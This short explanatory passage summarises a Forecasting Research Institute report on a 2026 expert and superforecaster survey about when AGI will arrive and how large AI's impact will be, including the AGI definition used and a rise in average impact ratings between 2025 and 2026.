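The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a LEAP survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happened. To count as AGI, an AI must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The institute gives no earlier forecast for the same question,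 so readers can't tell from the 2050 date whether experts changed their minds.

It does report one revision, in ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040. Panellists gave these ratings in mid-2025 and again in this survey, on a ten-point scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The post doesn't give their reasons or mention assistant memory. The institute also asked the panel what would enable or block AGI by 2040, and some panellists may have named memory in their detailed answers, which it published separately.
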